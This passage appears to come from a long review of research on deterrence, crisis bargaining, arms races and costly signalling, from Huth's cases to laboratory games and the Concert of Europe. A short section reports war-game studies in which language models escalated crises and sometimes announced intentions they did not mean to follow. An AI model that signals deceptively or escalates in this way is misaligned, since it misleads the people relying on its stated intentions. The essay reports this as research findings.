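Fearon (1994), in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*, re-ran the equation as a logit, a close relative of probit, and added nuclear weapons as a factor. His coefficients imply a 32 per cent chance of success for a non-nuclear defender whose side has as many troops as the attacker, both at the scene and in reserve. This defender also follows neither policy, and it has not humiliated the attacker or backed down to it in an earlier crisis. Each row below changes one thing about this defender.

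| What changes | Coefficient (standard error) | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Firm-but-flexible diplomacy | 1.85 (0.91) | 75% |
| Tit-for-tat military moves | 1.59 (0.84) | 70% |
| Twice the attacker's troops at the scene | 1.28 (0.63) | 63% |
| Twice the attacker's short-term forces | 1.76 (0.80) | 73% |
| Nuclear weapons | 1.36 (1.00) | 65% |
| Defender backed down in their last crisis | −2.12 (1.30) | 5% |
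| Defender bullied the attacker in their last crisis | −1.31 (0.88) | 11% |

A defender that followed both policies would have a 94 per cent chance. By this estimate, a sensible diplomatic posture helped at least as much as doubling the troops at the scene. But the order of the top four rows means little, because each estimate is only about two standard errors from zero and a few different cases could change the order.

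The last two rows bear on the use of strength as leverage. A defender that had retreated before the same rival did badly the next time, as Acheson would have expected, but so did one that had bullied the rival or forced it into painful concessions. These are the least reliable numbers in the table, although Huth lists both patterns among his main findings.

An earlier study, Huth and Russett's *What Makes Deterrence Work?* (1984), examined 54 cases and found that deterrence succeeded more often where the defender had close economic and political ties to the state it was protecting. When Huth later included the defender's conduct in the crisis, trade and arms sales no longer had a reliable effect. He suspected that an attacker learns more about a defender's commitment from how it responds than from its trade figures.

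In the 24 cases since 1945, Fearon found that firm-but-flexible diplomacy still correlated with success (0.44), but the correlations for the two military factors, tit-for-tat and the local balance, nearly disappeared (0.07 and 0.08), though 24 cases are very few.

In 20 of the 58 crises, a small state challenged a great power's protégé, as when Guatemala threatened Belize and Britain stepped in. The great power succeeded in 18 of them. In the other 38 cases, which include all the confrontations between great powers, defenders succeeded 16 times, or 42 per cent. Many of the successes therefore involved great powers deterring much weaker states, which is not the situation that Acheson or Churchill had in mind.

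### Reciprocity, bullying and appeasement

Russell Leng, an American political scientist, came to a similar view by following the moves each side made through a crisis, rather than asking whether a defender prevented an attack. He used day-by-day records of threats, promises and actions. In *Influence Strategies, Success, and War*, Wheeler and Leng (1979) sorted governments' behaviour in twenty serious twentieth-century disputes into four strategies. A bully answers resistance with heavier threats. An appeaser offers more until the other side is satisfied. A reciprocating government answers firmness with firmness and concessions with concessions. A government working by trial and error repeats whatever got a good response last time. Wheeler and Leng found that reciprocating was the best way to avoid a diplomatic defeat without going to war, especially against a bully.

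In a later study, *Interstate Crisis Behavior, 1816-1980*, Leng (1993) concluded that realists, who stress power and resolve, and psychologists, who stress fear and resentment, were each partly right. He recommended a firm-but-flexible strategy that draws on both views.

His article *Reciprocating Influence Strategies in Interstate Crisis Bargaining* examines when reciprocity works. It worked better when a government showed resolve before making cooperative offers. This is Acheson's sequence, carried out over days or weeks instead of years. Reciprocity also worked better when governments combined threats with inducements and stated their intentions openly, so that the other side did not have to guess what a move meant.

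The governments that reciprocated tended to be democracies that were defending the status quo or had already changed it in their own favour by a fait accompli. A state in that position has what it wants and only needs to keep it, so the position may explain some of the success attributed to reciprocity.

More recent work by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, led to much the same advice but drew only on American cases. In *What Deters and Why*, Mazarr, Chan and colleagues (2018) coded 39 American attempts since 1945 to protect other countries from attack and studied four episodes closely. They concluded that the attacker's motivation matters most, and that attackers act out of desperation more often than opportunism. A weakly motivated attacker is easy to deter, but one whose sense of threat borders on paranoia may be impossible to deter. The researchers therefore advised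 the United States to ease a rival's security fears while making its own commitments clear. They also found that successful deterrence typically involved some compromise.

Mazarr and colleagues also found no case in which deterrence failed when the United States had been entirely clear about its interests and intentions. This is weaker evidence for plain speaking than it appears, because clarity is hard to judge fairly afterwards. When a warning fails, historians look for ambiguity that explains the failure, and they will find some in most diplomatic records.

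### Thirty-four successes, or two

The reliability of Huth's results depends on his list of cases. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, who study the psychology of decision-making in crises, rejected most of it in *Deterrence: The Elusive Dependent Variable* (1990). Huth and Bruce Russett count 34 of the 58 cases as successes, nearly 60 per cent. According to Fearon's *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (2002), Lebow and Stein accepted only 10 cases as real deterrence encounters and saw at most two successes among them.

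The two pairs of scholars agreed on what deterrence is but not on how to tell whether a government meant to attack. Huth and Russett required visible signs, such as public threats or troop movements, that at least one of the attacker's leaders was recommending or considering force. Lebow and Stein objected that governments move troops for many reasons. They wanted documents and historical context to show that the attacker seriously intended to attack and the defender to resist.

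Huth and Russett (1990), in *Testing Deterrence Theory*, replied that no such documents are available for some of the crises. They wanted rules that other scholars could apply the same way to every case, and argued that keeping only the most serious attackers would bias the sample.

They counted an attack as a failure of deterrence only if it caused more than 200 to 250 deaths, which produces some odd results. In 1970 Syria sent forces into Jordan despite Israeli threats, but too few people died to meet that threshold, so they counted the case as an Israeli success.

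Both lists are biased. Behaviour alone can't always reveal a bluff, so a list based on it may count a warning as a success when there was no attack to prevent. A government that heeds a warning early, before it has drawn up plans, leaves little evidence that it ever meant to attack, so a list that requires documentary proof of intent will tend to leave out more successes than failures.

### The crises that never happened

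Fearon thought the dispute over coding obscured a larger problem, which is that observed crises are a biased sample of all the occasions on which a crisis might have occurred. A crisis enters the data only if a challenger decides to start one, and that decision depends on how the challenger expects the defender to react.

Suppose two small countries each face 100 potential attackers over the years. In each group, 20 would press on once they had begun, whatever anyone said, and the other 80 are opportunists who would back down if a stronger state warned them.

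The first country has a powerful ally, and everybody knows it. Because an attack would almost certainly lead to a fight, 10 of the determined attackers and 78 of the opportunists do not start a crisis, so only 12 crises occur. The ally issues a warning in each. Two opportunists back down and 10 determined attackers go ahead, so the ally's warnings succeed 17 per cent of the time.

Nobody knows whether anyone would defend the second country, so all 20 determined attackers and 60 of the opportunists challenge it. A defender then warns all 80, and the 60 opportunists withdraw, which gives the warnings a success rate of 75 per cent.

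The country with the ally suffered 10 attacks, compared with 20 for the country without one. But a scholar who studied only these 92 crises would conclude that an alliance makes warnings less effective, because the data do not include the crises that the alliance prevented.

Lebow and Stein's ten cases are much like the first country's twelve. Lebow and Stein removed the crises in which a threat did not seem serious, and this removed most of the opportunists. Fearon would expect a low success rate among the rest.

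He illustrates the two ends of the range with German decisions. In the Venezuelan dispute of 1903, Germany used force to collect debts after enquiries in Washington suggested that the United States would not object. When the Americans concentrated a large fleet in the Caribbean, Germany accepted arbitration, although it had no strong reason to think that Theodore Roosevelt would go to war. In July 1914 Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg apparently put the chance of Russian intervention at about even and backed Austria anyway. Russia's military preparations later that month were a more believable threat than the American fleet had been, and they convinced Berlin that Russia would probably fight. They did not stop Germany, whose leaders had accepted that risk from the start.

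Fearon also tested the argument on Huth's cases. When deterrence failed, defenders were somewhat more likely to fight for an ally or a close neighbour, so both ties were real signs of commitment. Across all 58 crises, however, deterrence was slightly less likely to succeed when these ties were present. The correlations with success were −0.12 for an alliance and −0.17 for closeness, whereas a simple theory of credibility predicts positive ones. Trade fitted the argument less well, because it was associated with a willingness to fight but had almost no relation to success.

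Since 1945, deterrence has worked in 12 of the 15 cases in which the defender had nuclear weapons and in 2 of the 9 in which it did not. Fearon doubts that nuclear threats directly caused this difference, because he finds at most two cases in which one could have persuaded the challenger to back off. Challengers mostly avoided issues that a nuclear state was sure to care about. They tested it on peripheral interests and withdrew when it resisted.

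Kugler, Organski and Fox (1980), in *Deterrence and the Arms Race*, read the same period as evidence that nuclear superiority matters surprisingly little. They note that the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in 1948, when only the United States had atomic bombs, and that China attacked American forces in Korea two years later without having any. Huth lists Berlin as an American success because the Soviets never attacked the city, while Kugler and colleagues consider it a failure because the Soviets dared to blockade it. Both descriptions are accurate, since American strength did not prevent the crisis but may have limited how far it went.

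The benefits of dialogue are similarly hard to measure. If regular talks settle a dispute before anyone makes a threat, the dispute doesn't appear in the data, which then include only the talks that accompanied a crisis. A count of crises could therefore make a very useful channel look worthless.

Selection effects are less of a problem for the finding about firm-but-flexible diplomacy. A challenger can observe an alliance before making a threat, but can't be sure how the defender will bargain afterwards. Fearon accepts that a defender's conduct during the crisis should affect the outcome, because the challenger learns something new from it.

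Another doubt is that defenders choose their diplomacy to suit the opponent. A defender that sees its rival looking for a way out can be flexible, while one that faces a determined attacker may resort to threats, or panic and concede. Flexibility would then correlate with success even if it had no effect on the outcome.

### When more strength means more war

Ordinary probit and logit models assume that each extra division pushes the outcome in the same direction. Signorino and Tarar, in *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence* (2006), argued that this assumption is wrong when two governments are trying to anticipate each other. They re-analysed the 58 cases with an equation based on a two-step game. The attacker first decides whether to attack, based partly on how likely the defender is to fight. If attacked, the defender then fights or gives in. The balance of forces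 affects both decisions.

They calculated the probabilities for three hypothetical defenders without nuclear weapons or an alliance with the protégé. The defenders differ mainly in the size of their forces, although trade and arms sales between defender and protégé also increase with force size.

| Defending side's forces, relative to the attacker's | Chance that the attacker holds back | Chance of war | Attacker holds back, with tit-for-tat | Attacker holds back, with firm-but-flexible diplomacy |
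|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | about 0% | 2% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Three-quarters | about 0% | 96% | about 100% | about 0% |
| One and a quarter | 76% | 24% | about 100% | about 100% |

The weakest defenders give in, so they rarely end up at war. A defender with three-quarters of the attacker's forces is strong enough to fight but not to deter an attack, and war becomes almost certain. War becomes less likely again only when the defender is stronger still. A state that builds up from weakness may therefore go through a period when war is more likely than when it started, which is a problem for a policy of building strength before negotiating.

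The two right-hand columns are the most relevant to dialogue from strength. In Fearon's logit model, a defender with half the attacker's forces, both at the scene and in reserve, could raise its chance of success from 9 per cent to about 40 per cent through firm-but-flexible diplomacy alone. In Signorino and Tarar's model, the same diplomacy does not improve such a defender's chances. It starts to help only when the defender's strength reaches somewhere between 0.75 and 1.25 times the attacker's. If Signorino and Tarar are right, good diplomacy needs military strength behind it, but at a level closer to parity than to a commanding lead.

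Tit-for-tat worked at a lower level of force. Signorino and Tarar give the example of the border between the Soviet Union and Manchukuo, Japan's puppet state in north-east China. In June 1937 Soviet troops seized some islands in a border river. Japan matched the Soviet forces in the area and the Soviets left, although they were stronger overall. A year later Soviet troops occupied a hill at Changkufeng. Japan, now tied down by its war in China, committed 10,000 troops against 20,000 Soviet troops, and the two armies fought over the hill.

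Another result fits the theory of preventive war. Attackers seemed to value fighting more when the defending side had more untapped industrial and demographic potential. Signorino and Tarar suggest that attackers preferred to fight before their opponent turned that potential into armed force, as many German officials felt about Russia before 1914. They add that selection may explain the result, because their data, like Huth's, begin only after the attacker has made a threat.

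These figures are less precise than they look. The equation matches 93 per cent of the outcomes, but a close fit is easy to get with 21 coefficients estimated from only 58 crises. The broad pattern, in which war is most likely at middling strength, makes sense theoretically, but adding a dozen cases could easily move the exact points at which diplomacy starts to work.

### Do arms races lead to war?

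If strength promotes peace, two rivals that both build up their forces should be no more likely to fight than two that don't. Michael Wallace tested this in *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979) by checking whether both sides' military spending had grown unusually fast before each of 99 serious disputes involving great powers between 1816 and 1965.

| | Became a war | Did not | Share that became wars |
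|---|---|---|---|
| Dispute followed an arms race | 23 | 5 | 82% |
| Dispute did not follow an arms race | 3 | 68 | 4% |

Few results in the study of war are so lopsided, and other scholars soon re-examined Wallace's coding. He had counted each pair of opposing states separately, so one war between two alliances of three states each could appear in his table nine times. Most of his 26 wars were pairs from the two world wars, which means his figures rest on far fewer independent events than they seem to.

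In *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look* (1983), Paul Diehl merged such pairs and used a simpler test for a mutual build-up: both states had to have raised military spending by at least 8 per cent a year over the three years before the dispute. The relationship Wallace had found almost disappeared. Only a quarter of the disputes that followed a build-up became wars, and 10 of Diehl's 13 wars had no mutual build-up before them.

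Susan Sample tried to settle the matter in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) by comparing the different measures on a common set of disputes. She found that mutual build-ups made escalation more likely, though by much less than in Wallace's table. In her work the link is clear for great powers before the Second World War but not after it. Nuclear weapons are the obvious explanation, but the Cold War also differed from earlier periods in other ways and is only one case.

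Even a firm correlation between arms races and war could have two explanations. Arms races could make war more likely, as the spiral model holds, or governments could be arming because they already expect a war, in which case an agreement to stop the race would not settle the underlying dispute. Both explanations have had defenders in the case of the Anglo-German naval race before 1914.

It is also hard to tell whether two countries are racing. Kugler and colleagues describe a rival explanation of military budgets, in which each year's figure is last year's plus whatever the armed services and their political allies can add. Two such budgets can rise together for a decade without either government reacting to the other. Wallace and Diehl both measured growth in spending, so their build-ups probably include some of these coincidences. Talks that reduced spending in such a case would save money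 without making war less likely.

### Cooperation in ordinary times

In *Universalism vs. Particularism* (1984), the Swedish peace researcher Peter Wallensteen studied whole periods rather than individual disputes, separating the years when the great powers tried to work by shared rules from those when each put its own interests first. His periods of shared rules were 1816–1848 (the Concert of Europe), 1871–1895 (Bismarck's alliances), 1919–1932 (the hopeful years of the League of Nations) and 1963–1976 (détente). These periods add up to about 86 years, and all the wars between great powers fell in the remaining years, which were fewer. Great powers went on fighting smaller states in both kinds of period.

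This is the most encouraging statistic for believers in dialogue, but it rests on only four periods of cooperation. Wallensteen also chose those periods knowing when the wars had happened, and a historian is likely to date the end of cooperation to when things started to go wrong. Two of the periods began just after a general war, when the great powers were exhausted and the losers were in no condition to fight again. Shared rules may have kept the peace, but the peace may also have had other causes and made the rules easy to keep.

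In *Three-Way Street* (1990), Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman studied how the United States, the Soviet Union and China treated one another during the Cold War, using long series of news reports scored from hostile to friendly. To look for cause and effect, they tested whether a friendlier turn by one government made a friendlier turn by another more likely soon afterwards, allowing for each government's own recent behaviour. On the whole it did. The superpowers returned cooperation as well as hostility, so a conciliatory move did not simply invite the other side to take advantage, as the deterrence model suggests it might.

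They also found that a government's behaviour one month was a good guide to its behaviour the next, whatever its rival did, so a single gesture could easily have little effect. That favours a sustained series of initiatives over one dramatic summit. The timing of events is better evidence of cause than correlation alone, though it isn't proof. Two governments may both become friendlier because of something outside their relations, such as a budget crisis or a common enemy, and the one that reacts first will look like the cause.

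Research on leaders' visits avoids part of this problem. In *Does Public Diplomacy Sway Foreign Public Opinion?* (2021), Benjamin Goldsmith, Yusaku Horiuchi and Kelly Matush used surveys that happened to be under way when a foreign leader arrived. They compared people who answered shortly before the visit with those who answered shortly after, and found that visits raised public approval of the visitor. Since both groups lived in the same country in the same weeks, the result can't be due to leaders choosing to visit countries that already liked them. But higher approval of a visiting leader doesn't show that the risk of war has fallen.

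## Experiments and simulated crises

Historical records leave it unclear whether flexible diplomacy prevents wars or whether governments are flexible mainly when war is already unlikely. Experimenters avoid this problem by deciding at random who may send a message, who makes the first concession and who is stronger. If groups assigned to different conditions behave differently, the conditions are the likely cause. However, players in a laboratory can seldom lose more than a few dollars.

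### Osgood's way out of an arms race

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a procedure for two hostile powers that are each afraid to disarm first. He called it GRIT, for "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction". A textbook chapter, eCampusOntario's *Conflict Management Strategies for Groups and Teams*, now recommends the five-step procedure for serious quarrels at work.

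1. One government announces publicly that it wants to reduce tension and will make a series of small concessions.
2. It describes the first concession, sets a date, and invites the rival to do something similar, but does not wait for a promise.
3. It carries out the concession on time and in a way the rival can check.
4. It continues for a while even if the rival does nothing, because a suspicious rival will probably dismiss the first few steps as propaganda.
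5. If the rival responds in kind, the next concessions can be larger. If the rival takes advantage, the government retaliates just enough to restore its position and then resumes.

A government using GRIT keeps its nuclear deterrent and adequate conventional forces, so no single concession endangers it. GRIT resembles Churchill's policy of negotiating while staying strong, but it adds concessions to the talks. John F. Kennedy's initiatives towards Moscow in 1963 followed a similar pattern.

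Svenn Lindskold, a psychologist at Ohio University, spent years testing the idea with the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players earns more by competing, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both compete. *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction* (Lindskold, 1979) had 96 people play against a simulated opponent that cooperated half the time in the first ten trials. In the second block, the opponent carried on as before for some subjects. For the others, it announced conciliatory moves and carried them out, with some retaliation. In the last block it cooperated every time, which gave subjects a chance to exploit it.

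A later experiment of this kind compared two handwritten notes. One offered to cooperate if the subject did. The other promised to cooperate unconditionally and explained that this was how both players could earn the most. Subjects cooperated more after either note than after none, but the unconditional promise worked better. Its advantage was largest at the end, when the opponent was cooperating every time and was easiest to exploit. This weighs against the view that a concession should always require something in return, although the subjects could gain only points by cheating.

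The evidence on retaliation is weaker. In another experiment, the opponent first responded to a penalty from the subject and then began making honest promises to cooperate. Subjects initially cooperated more if the opponent's penalty had matched theirs than if it had been 5 or 20 points. The difference soon faded, perhaps because the opponent never punished subjects for exploiting its promises. An opponent that had not retaliated did not do significantly worse than one that had retaliated equally.

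In *Conciliatory Strategies and Relative Power* (1980), Lindskold and Robert Aronoff tested the role of strength by giving the conciliatory player more power than the subject, equal power or less. GRIT drew cooperation even without superior power, which fits the theoretical case for security rather than superiority. But the weak players in these games were safe in a way that weak states are not. A state that concedes too much to an aggressor may lose the means to retaliate, which GRIT requires it to keep.

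### When both players are armed

Many experiments have compared games played with and without communication. Daniel Balliet combined their results in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2010) and found that communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation, which is a large effect in psychology. Face-to-face discussion helped more than twice as much as written messages. This supports meeting in person over exchanging notes, but the players in most of these games had no weapons and little reason to fear each other.

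In *The Effect of Threat upon Interpersonal Bargaining* (1960), Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss had two players run trucking companies whose shortest routes shared a stretch of one-lane road. Each player lost money while their truck was delayed. Some players also had something like a weapon, a gate that could block the other's truck. Without gates, a pair made a joint profit of about $2 in imaginary money over 20 trips. If one player had a gate, the pair lost about $4, and if both had gates, they lost nearly $9. Even players who had the only gate did worse than players in games without gates.

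In a follow-up published in 1962, Deutsch and Krauss let the players talk over an intercom. Most said little, and the results did not improve. When the experimenters required them to talk on every trip, pairs with one gate did better but pairs with two did not. Krauss and Deutsch later coached players to make proposals that would seem fair to both sides, and this helped more than telling them to talk.

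The trucking game is evidence against strength as leverage. It is weaker evidence about strength as security, because a gate could hurt the other company but could not protect its owner from a loss. The game does not include Glaser's distinction between forces that threaten and forces that only protect.

### Threats that cost nothing

Both players in the trucking game could gain by taking turns on the road. Talk should matter less when one player wants to deter the other and has a strong incentive to bluff. Tingley and Walter (2011), in *Can Cheap Talk Deter?*, tested this with a game in which one defender faced eight possible challengers in turn.

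One defender in three was strong, meaning that it earned more by fighting a challenger than by giving in. A weak defender earned 160 points by giving in and 70 by fighting. Challengers knew the odds but not which kind of defender they were facing, though they could see how it had treated earlier challengers. The subjects played the whole sequence five times without communicating. Then the experimenters let each defender tell each challenger privately whether it would fight. Later challengers did not see these messages, so a defender could bluff without their finding out.

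If Fearon's argument about cheap talk holds, a defender's threat to fight should have no effect. Defenders made this threat 91 per cent of the time. Yet the proportion of first challengers who went ahead fell from 83 per cent in the games without messages to 38 per cent after a threat. Among second challengers whose defender had not yet faced a challenge, it fell from 100 per cent to 52 per cent.

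The effect then disappeared. Later challengers could judge the defender by its record, and by the end of the sequence a threat made them slightly more likely to challenge. This suggests that words matter most when the two sides have little history with each other, so the finding may apply more to a new, untested leader than to two governments that have watched each other for decades.

Making a threat also affected the person who made it. Weak defenders were on average 16 percentage points more likely to fight the first challenger if they had threatened to, although they gained nothing by keeping their word. Defenders who had already backed down once fought later challengers 17 per cent of the time when they could make threats and less than 3 per cent when they couldn't. So a threat may prevent a challenge but make a fight more likely if the challenge comes. On balance, threats probably prevented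 fights in the opening round, because far fewer people challenged.

Tingley and Walter suspect the threats worked because some players understood the game better than others, and a threat showed that the sender knew how to play. The players may also have disliked lying or wanted to be consistent. The result rests on only 16 challengers, and everyone played the silent version first. But practice is unlikely to explain such a sudden drop, because behaviour had barely changed over the five silent repetitions.

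Other experiments on opposed interests have found that communication has less effect. Tingley and Walter cite one bargaining game in which messages made little difference and another, by Rachel Croson and colleagues, in which lying won better terms at first but led to punishment later. The second result fits Sartori's theory that bluffing damages a state's later diplomacy.

### Costly signals at the receiving end

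Threats that cost money to make may work less well than theory predicts, even if threats that cost nothing work better. *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek 2016) reports three experiments in which some players could give up money to show that they were determined to resist. Quek randomly made some players more determined, and they were more likely to pay, as the theory of costly signals predicts. But their opponents did not back down in the way the payers expected.

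Opponents were about as likely to yield whether or not the threat had cost anything. A free threat deterred 51 per cent of players in an online version of the experiment and 56 per cent in a laboratory version at MIT. A government that makes an expensive gesture may therefore think its message is obvious when the other side has hardly noticed the expense. Dialogue could help, since officials can ask how the other side understood a move.

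In a later study, *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) asked whether the size and kind of cost matter. He showed 1,707 American adults a short story in which Country X threatens war unless Country Z leaves a disputed territory. Each person read one version, with a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

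| What the threat costs X | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid already, and gone whatever X does | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Paid later, but only if X fails to carry out the threat | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Paid in instalments, whatever X does | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Paid already, but recovered if X carries out the threat | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A small cost was more convincing than none only in the last row. In the other three, respondents may have reasoned that a determined country would have accepted a higher cost. For instalments, even the difference between no cost and a high cost could easily be due to chance.

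Much military preparation belongs in that last row. A government that builds shelters or buys ammunition has already paid part of the cost of a war, so fighting would cost it less from then on. This may be why a build-up makes threats believable. But Quek asked only whether X would fight, so the results don't show whether Z would give way. A rival that believes a threat may respond by arming.

All four threats in the table's "no cost" column are strategically the same, because X bears no cost whatever happens. Their ratings still range from 3.11 to 4.45, a wider gap than a high cost produced in any of the first three rows. The wording of the story evidently affected the ratings about as much as the costs did, which is a reason for caution about studies of this kind.

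### Building trust without words

A gesture that requires a sacrifice can reassure as well as threaten. Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's theory of reassurance with 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, in 18 sessions at Purdue University. In each game, two players decided twice whether to cooperate. The computer assigned each player the role of security seeker or aggressor, with incentives like those in Kydd's model. Both players knew the chance that their partner was a security seeker, which was one in three, one in two or two in three.

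The second round was worth up to $1 to each player. The experimenters varied the first round's stakes from one-fifth of that amount to twice that amount to test whether trust grew most when the stakes were moderate, as Kydd expected.

The results followed the pattern Kydd's model predicts, but players cooperated much less often. When the first-round stakes were lowest, security seekers made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative first moves, so such a move was weak evidence that a player was a security seeker. When the stakes were highest, they made nearly 85 per cent, but few security seekers risked making one. Pairs of security seekers cooperated in the second round most often when the first round was worth 0.6 times as much as the second, and even then the rate was just over 40 per cent. The model predicts full cooperation between such pairs in 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and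 trust tested.

Initial trust mattered more than Kydd expected. When the chance of a friendly partner was two in three, cooperation between security seekers peaked at 54 per cent. When it was one in three, between 60 and 80 per cent of these pairs failed to cooperate even at moderate stakes.

Caution often lowered a player's expected earnings. With high trust and first-round stakes of 0.6, a security seeker could expect to earn $0.91 by cooperating at the start and $0.65 by holding back. Yoder and Haynes found that, in conditions where cooperating was the better choice, players who held back guessed their partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for players who cooperated. Those who held back also gained less trust in a partner who made a friendly move.

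Many players assumed the worst, which gives some support to offensive realists' account of human behaviour. But the players could not talk, so this is not evidence that dialogue fails. Balliet's results suggest that conversation would have helped the security seekers identify one another, though aggressors would have used it too.

Talk might even make reassurance harder in one respect. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Mutual uncertainty and credible reassurance*, examined the idea that states can reassure each other more easily if neither knows which acts the other regards as cooperative, because an aggressor then does not know what to fake. If a government tells its rival exactly what would reassure it, an aggressive rival may use that information to appear cooperative.

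### Hawks, doves and the same signal

In most models, a costly signal is equally informative to everyone who sees it. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) doubted this in *The Price of Peace*. They ran two survey experiments with members of the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief.

Doves, who were already inclined to see Iran's intentions as benign, became more trusting after a reassuring signal, while hawks tended to discount the evidence. The signal therefore widened the gap between the two groups instead of narrowing it. Kertzer and colleagues call the mechanism motivated scepticism, the habit of accepting evidence that suits one's existing beliefs and finding fault with the rest.

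If officials reason the same way, a concession may win over the faction that already favoured talks but not its opponents. Gorbachev's concessions persuaded many Western hawks, but only after several years and a long series of them. The finding also gives talks a practical use. A government can use them to learn who in the other capital is sceptical, and why, and then choose a gesture that answers the objection.

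A leader's reputation also matters at home. Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks, in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019), described American presidents to survey respondents and varied whether they were hawks or doves. Respondents were more willing to accept a conciliatory policy from a hawk. A reputation for toughness may therefore give a leader more freedom to talk, even if it does not impress the rival.

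### Crises played around a table

Crisis games are more realistic than these short exercises, because players must interpret events and choose from many possible actions. Few of them deliberately vary communication. An exception is *Framing, Uncertainty, and Hostile Communications in a Crisis Experiment* (2002), in which Rose McDermott, Jonathan Cowden and Cheryl Koopman controlled the tone of the messages that players received from the other side. Players who received hostile messages were much more likely to respond aggressively. Governments can also use a line of communication to insult each other as easily as to reassure each other, so a test of whether they are "in contact" would miss this difference.

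Intelligence Rising is a role-playing exercise in which teams acting as governments and technology companies compete to develop advanced AI. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues reviewed 43 games in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). They thought races between the teams were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Players often negotiated agreements but had trouble making them last.

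These observations come from the people who ran the games. No comparison group had to play without negotiating, and the designers had built the risks of a race into the rules. The exercise is better evidence about the problems negotiators would face, such as agreements that players find hard to enforce, than about how much safer talks would make the world.

### Language models as leaders

Since 2024, researchers have also used language models to play the leaders. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run eight fictional countries that could message one another on every turn. All five models (GPT-3.5, two versions of GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, all from 2022 or 2023) still tended to escalate. Because every game allowed messages, we can't tell whether the countries would have escalated more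 without them.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all released in 2025, against one another in simulated nuclear crises. On each turn a model signalled what it intended to do and then chose its action, so Payne could compare the two. The models sometimes announced intentions they did not mean to follow. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, and conflicts accelerated when both sides' signals were highly credible.

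The last result is not so strange, because honest threats, which show each side that the other will fight, prevent a war only if one of them is willing to settle. In Payne's games, no model chose to accommodate its opponent. Powell made a similar point about Britain and Hitler.

Such results depend on the instructions as well as the model. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter substantially reduced escalation by making two simple changes to the design of an earlier war game. Newer models have since replaced all those used in these studies and may behave differently under the same rules.

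### Who can stand in for a leader?

Experiments usually use students in place of leaders, and how much this matters depends on the claim. Yoder and Haynes argue that if leaders are more experienced and rational than undergraduates, they should follow Kydd's pattern at least as closely. By the same reasoning, leaders might also cooperate more often than the students did, so the low rates of cooperation are less certain to hold for leaders than the pattern is. Experience can also change behaviour in other ways. In a comparison by Alex Mintz and colleagues that Yoder and Haynes cite, military officers gathered less information than students and were less willing to do nothing.

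Online samples are older and more varied than student samples, but respondents to a survey like Quek's lose nothing by answering carelessly. Their answers may still be a fair guide to how politicians interpret signals. Keren Yarhi-Milo, Joshua Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon gave a crisis scenario to current and former members of the Israeli parliament, and Quek notes that these politicians responded to costly signals much as a national sample did. Whether someone is a hawk or a dove seems to matter more than whether they are a politician.

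Officials in a war game know how their governments work and which options a minister would reject. They also know that nobody will die, and they may take a risk to see what happens or hold back because colleagues are watching. Standing talks are supposed to build trust through years of dealing with the same counterpart, which a one-day game cannot reproduce.

Researchers can run the same simulated crisis hundreds of times with language models, which no group of officials would agree to do. But repeated runs of one model don't represent the independent judgments of different leaders, and the model may be imitating what people have written about crises, including fiction. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with more than 100 national security experts, using a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices were broadly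 similar to the experts' but differed significantly in the particular actions chosen. In a real crisis, such differences could determine whether the other side thinks an attack is coming.

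## Case histories from 1815 to 1939

Unlike players in a laboratory game, European leaders between 1815 and 1939 risked their armies, and some dealt with the same counterparts for decades. The Concert of Europe, Anglo-German relations before 1914 and the Munich agreement of 1938 combined strength and dialogue in different ways. Each case raises the questions of who was strong, what the governments discussed, what the rival wanted, and whether talking changed anybody's decision. All three are famous because of how they ended, so they are better evidence of how talks succeed or fail than of how often talks succeed.

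### The Concert of Europe

After defeating Napoleon, Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia agreed in November 1815 to keep meeting in peacetime to discuss their common interests. They admitted France in 1818. *The Concert of Europe and Great-Power Governance Today* (Lascurettes, 2017) lists 26 meetings that historians commonly count as part of the Concert. Monarchs or foreign ministers attended the congresses in person. After 1822, the powers did most of their work at conferences, where the host country's foreign minister met the ambassadors already posted to his capital and they recorded their agreements in signed protocols.

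The Concert had no permanent staff and no formal veto. Lascurettes thinks this looseness helped, because a veto would have let Prussia block the compromise over Saxony in 1815. The powers' main custom was that nobody humiliated a great power. They also expected to be consulted before anyone changed a border.

Russia had by far the largest army on paper, with 800,000 soldiers in 1816 against 255,000 for Britain, 220,000 for Austria and about 130,000 each for France and Prussia. Slantchev (2005) gives these figures in *Territory and Commitment* and adds that they overstated Russia's readiness for war. Britain had the strongest navy.

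### Belgium, 1830 to 1839

The victors of 1815 had joined Belgium to the Netherlands as a barrier against France. In August 1830 the Belgians rose against their Dutch king, William I. Many people in France wanted to help them and perhaps annex them, while Prussia moved troops to the border and considered helping William. France warned that it would respond if Prussia intervened. Slantchev argues that this deterred the Prussians, who would not fight without support from other powers. Then a rising in Poland at the end of November tied down the Russian army.

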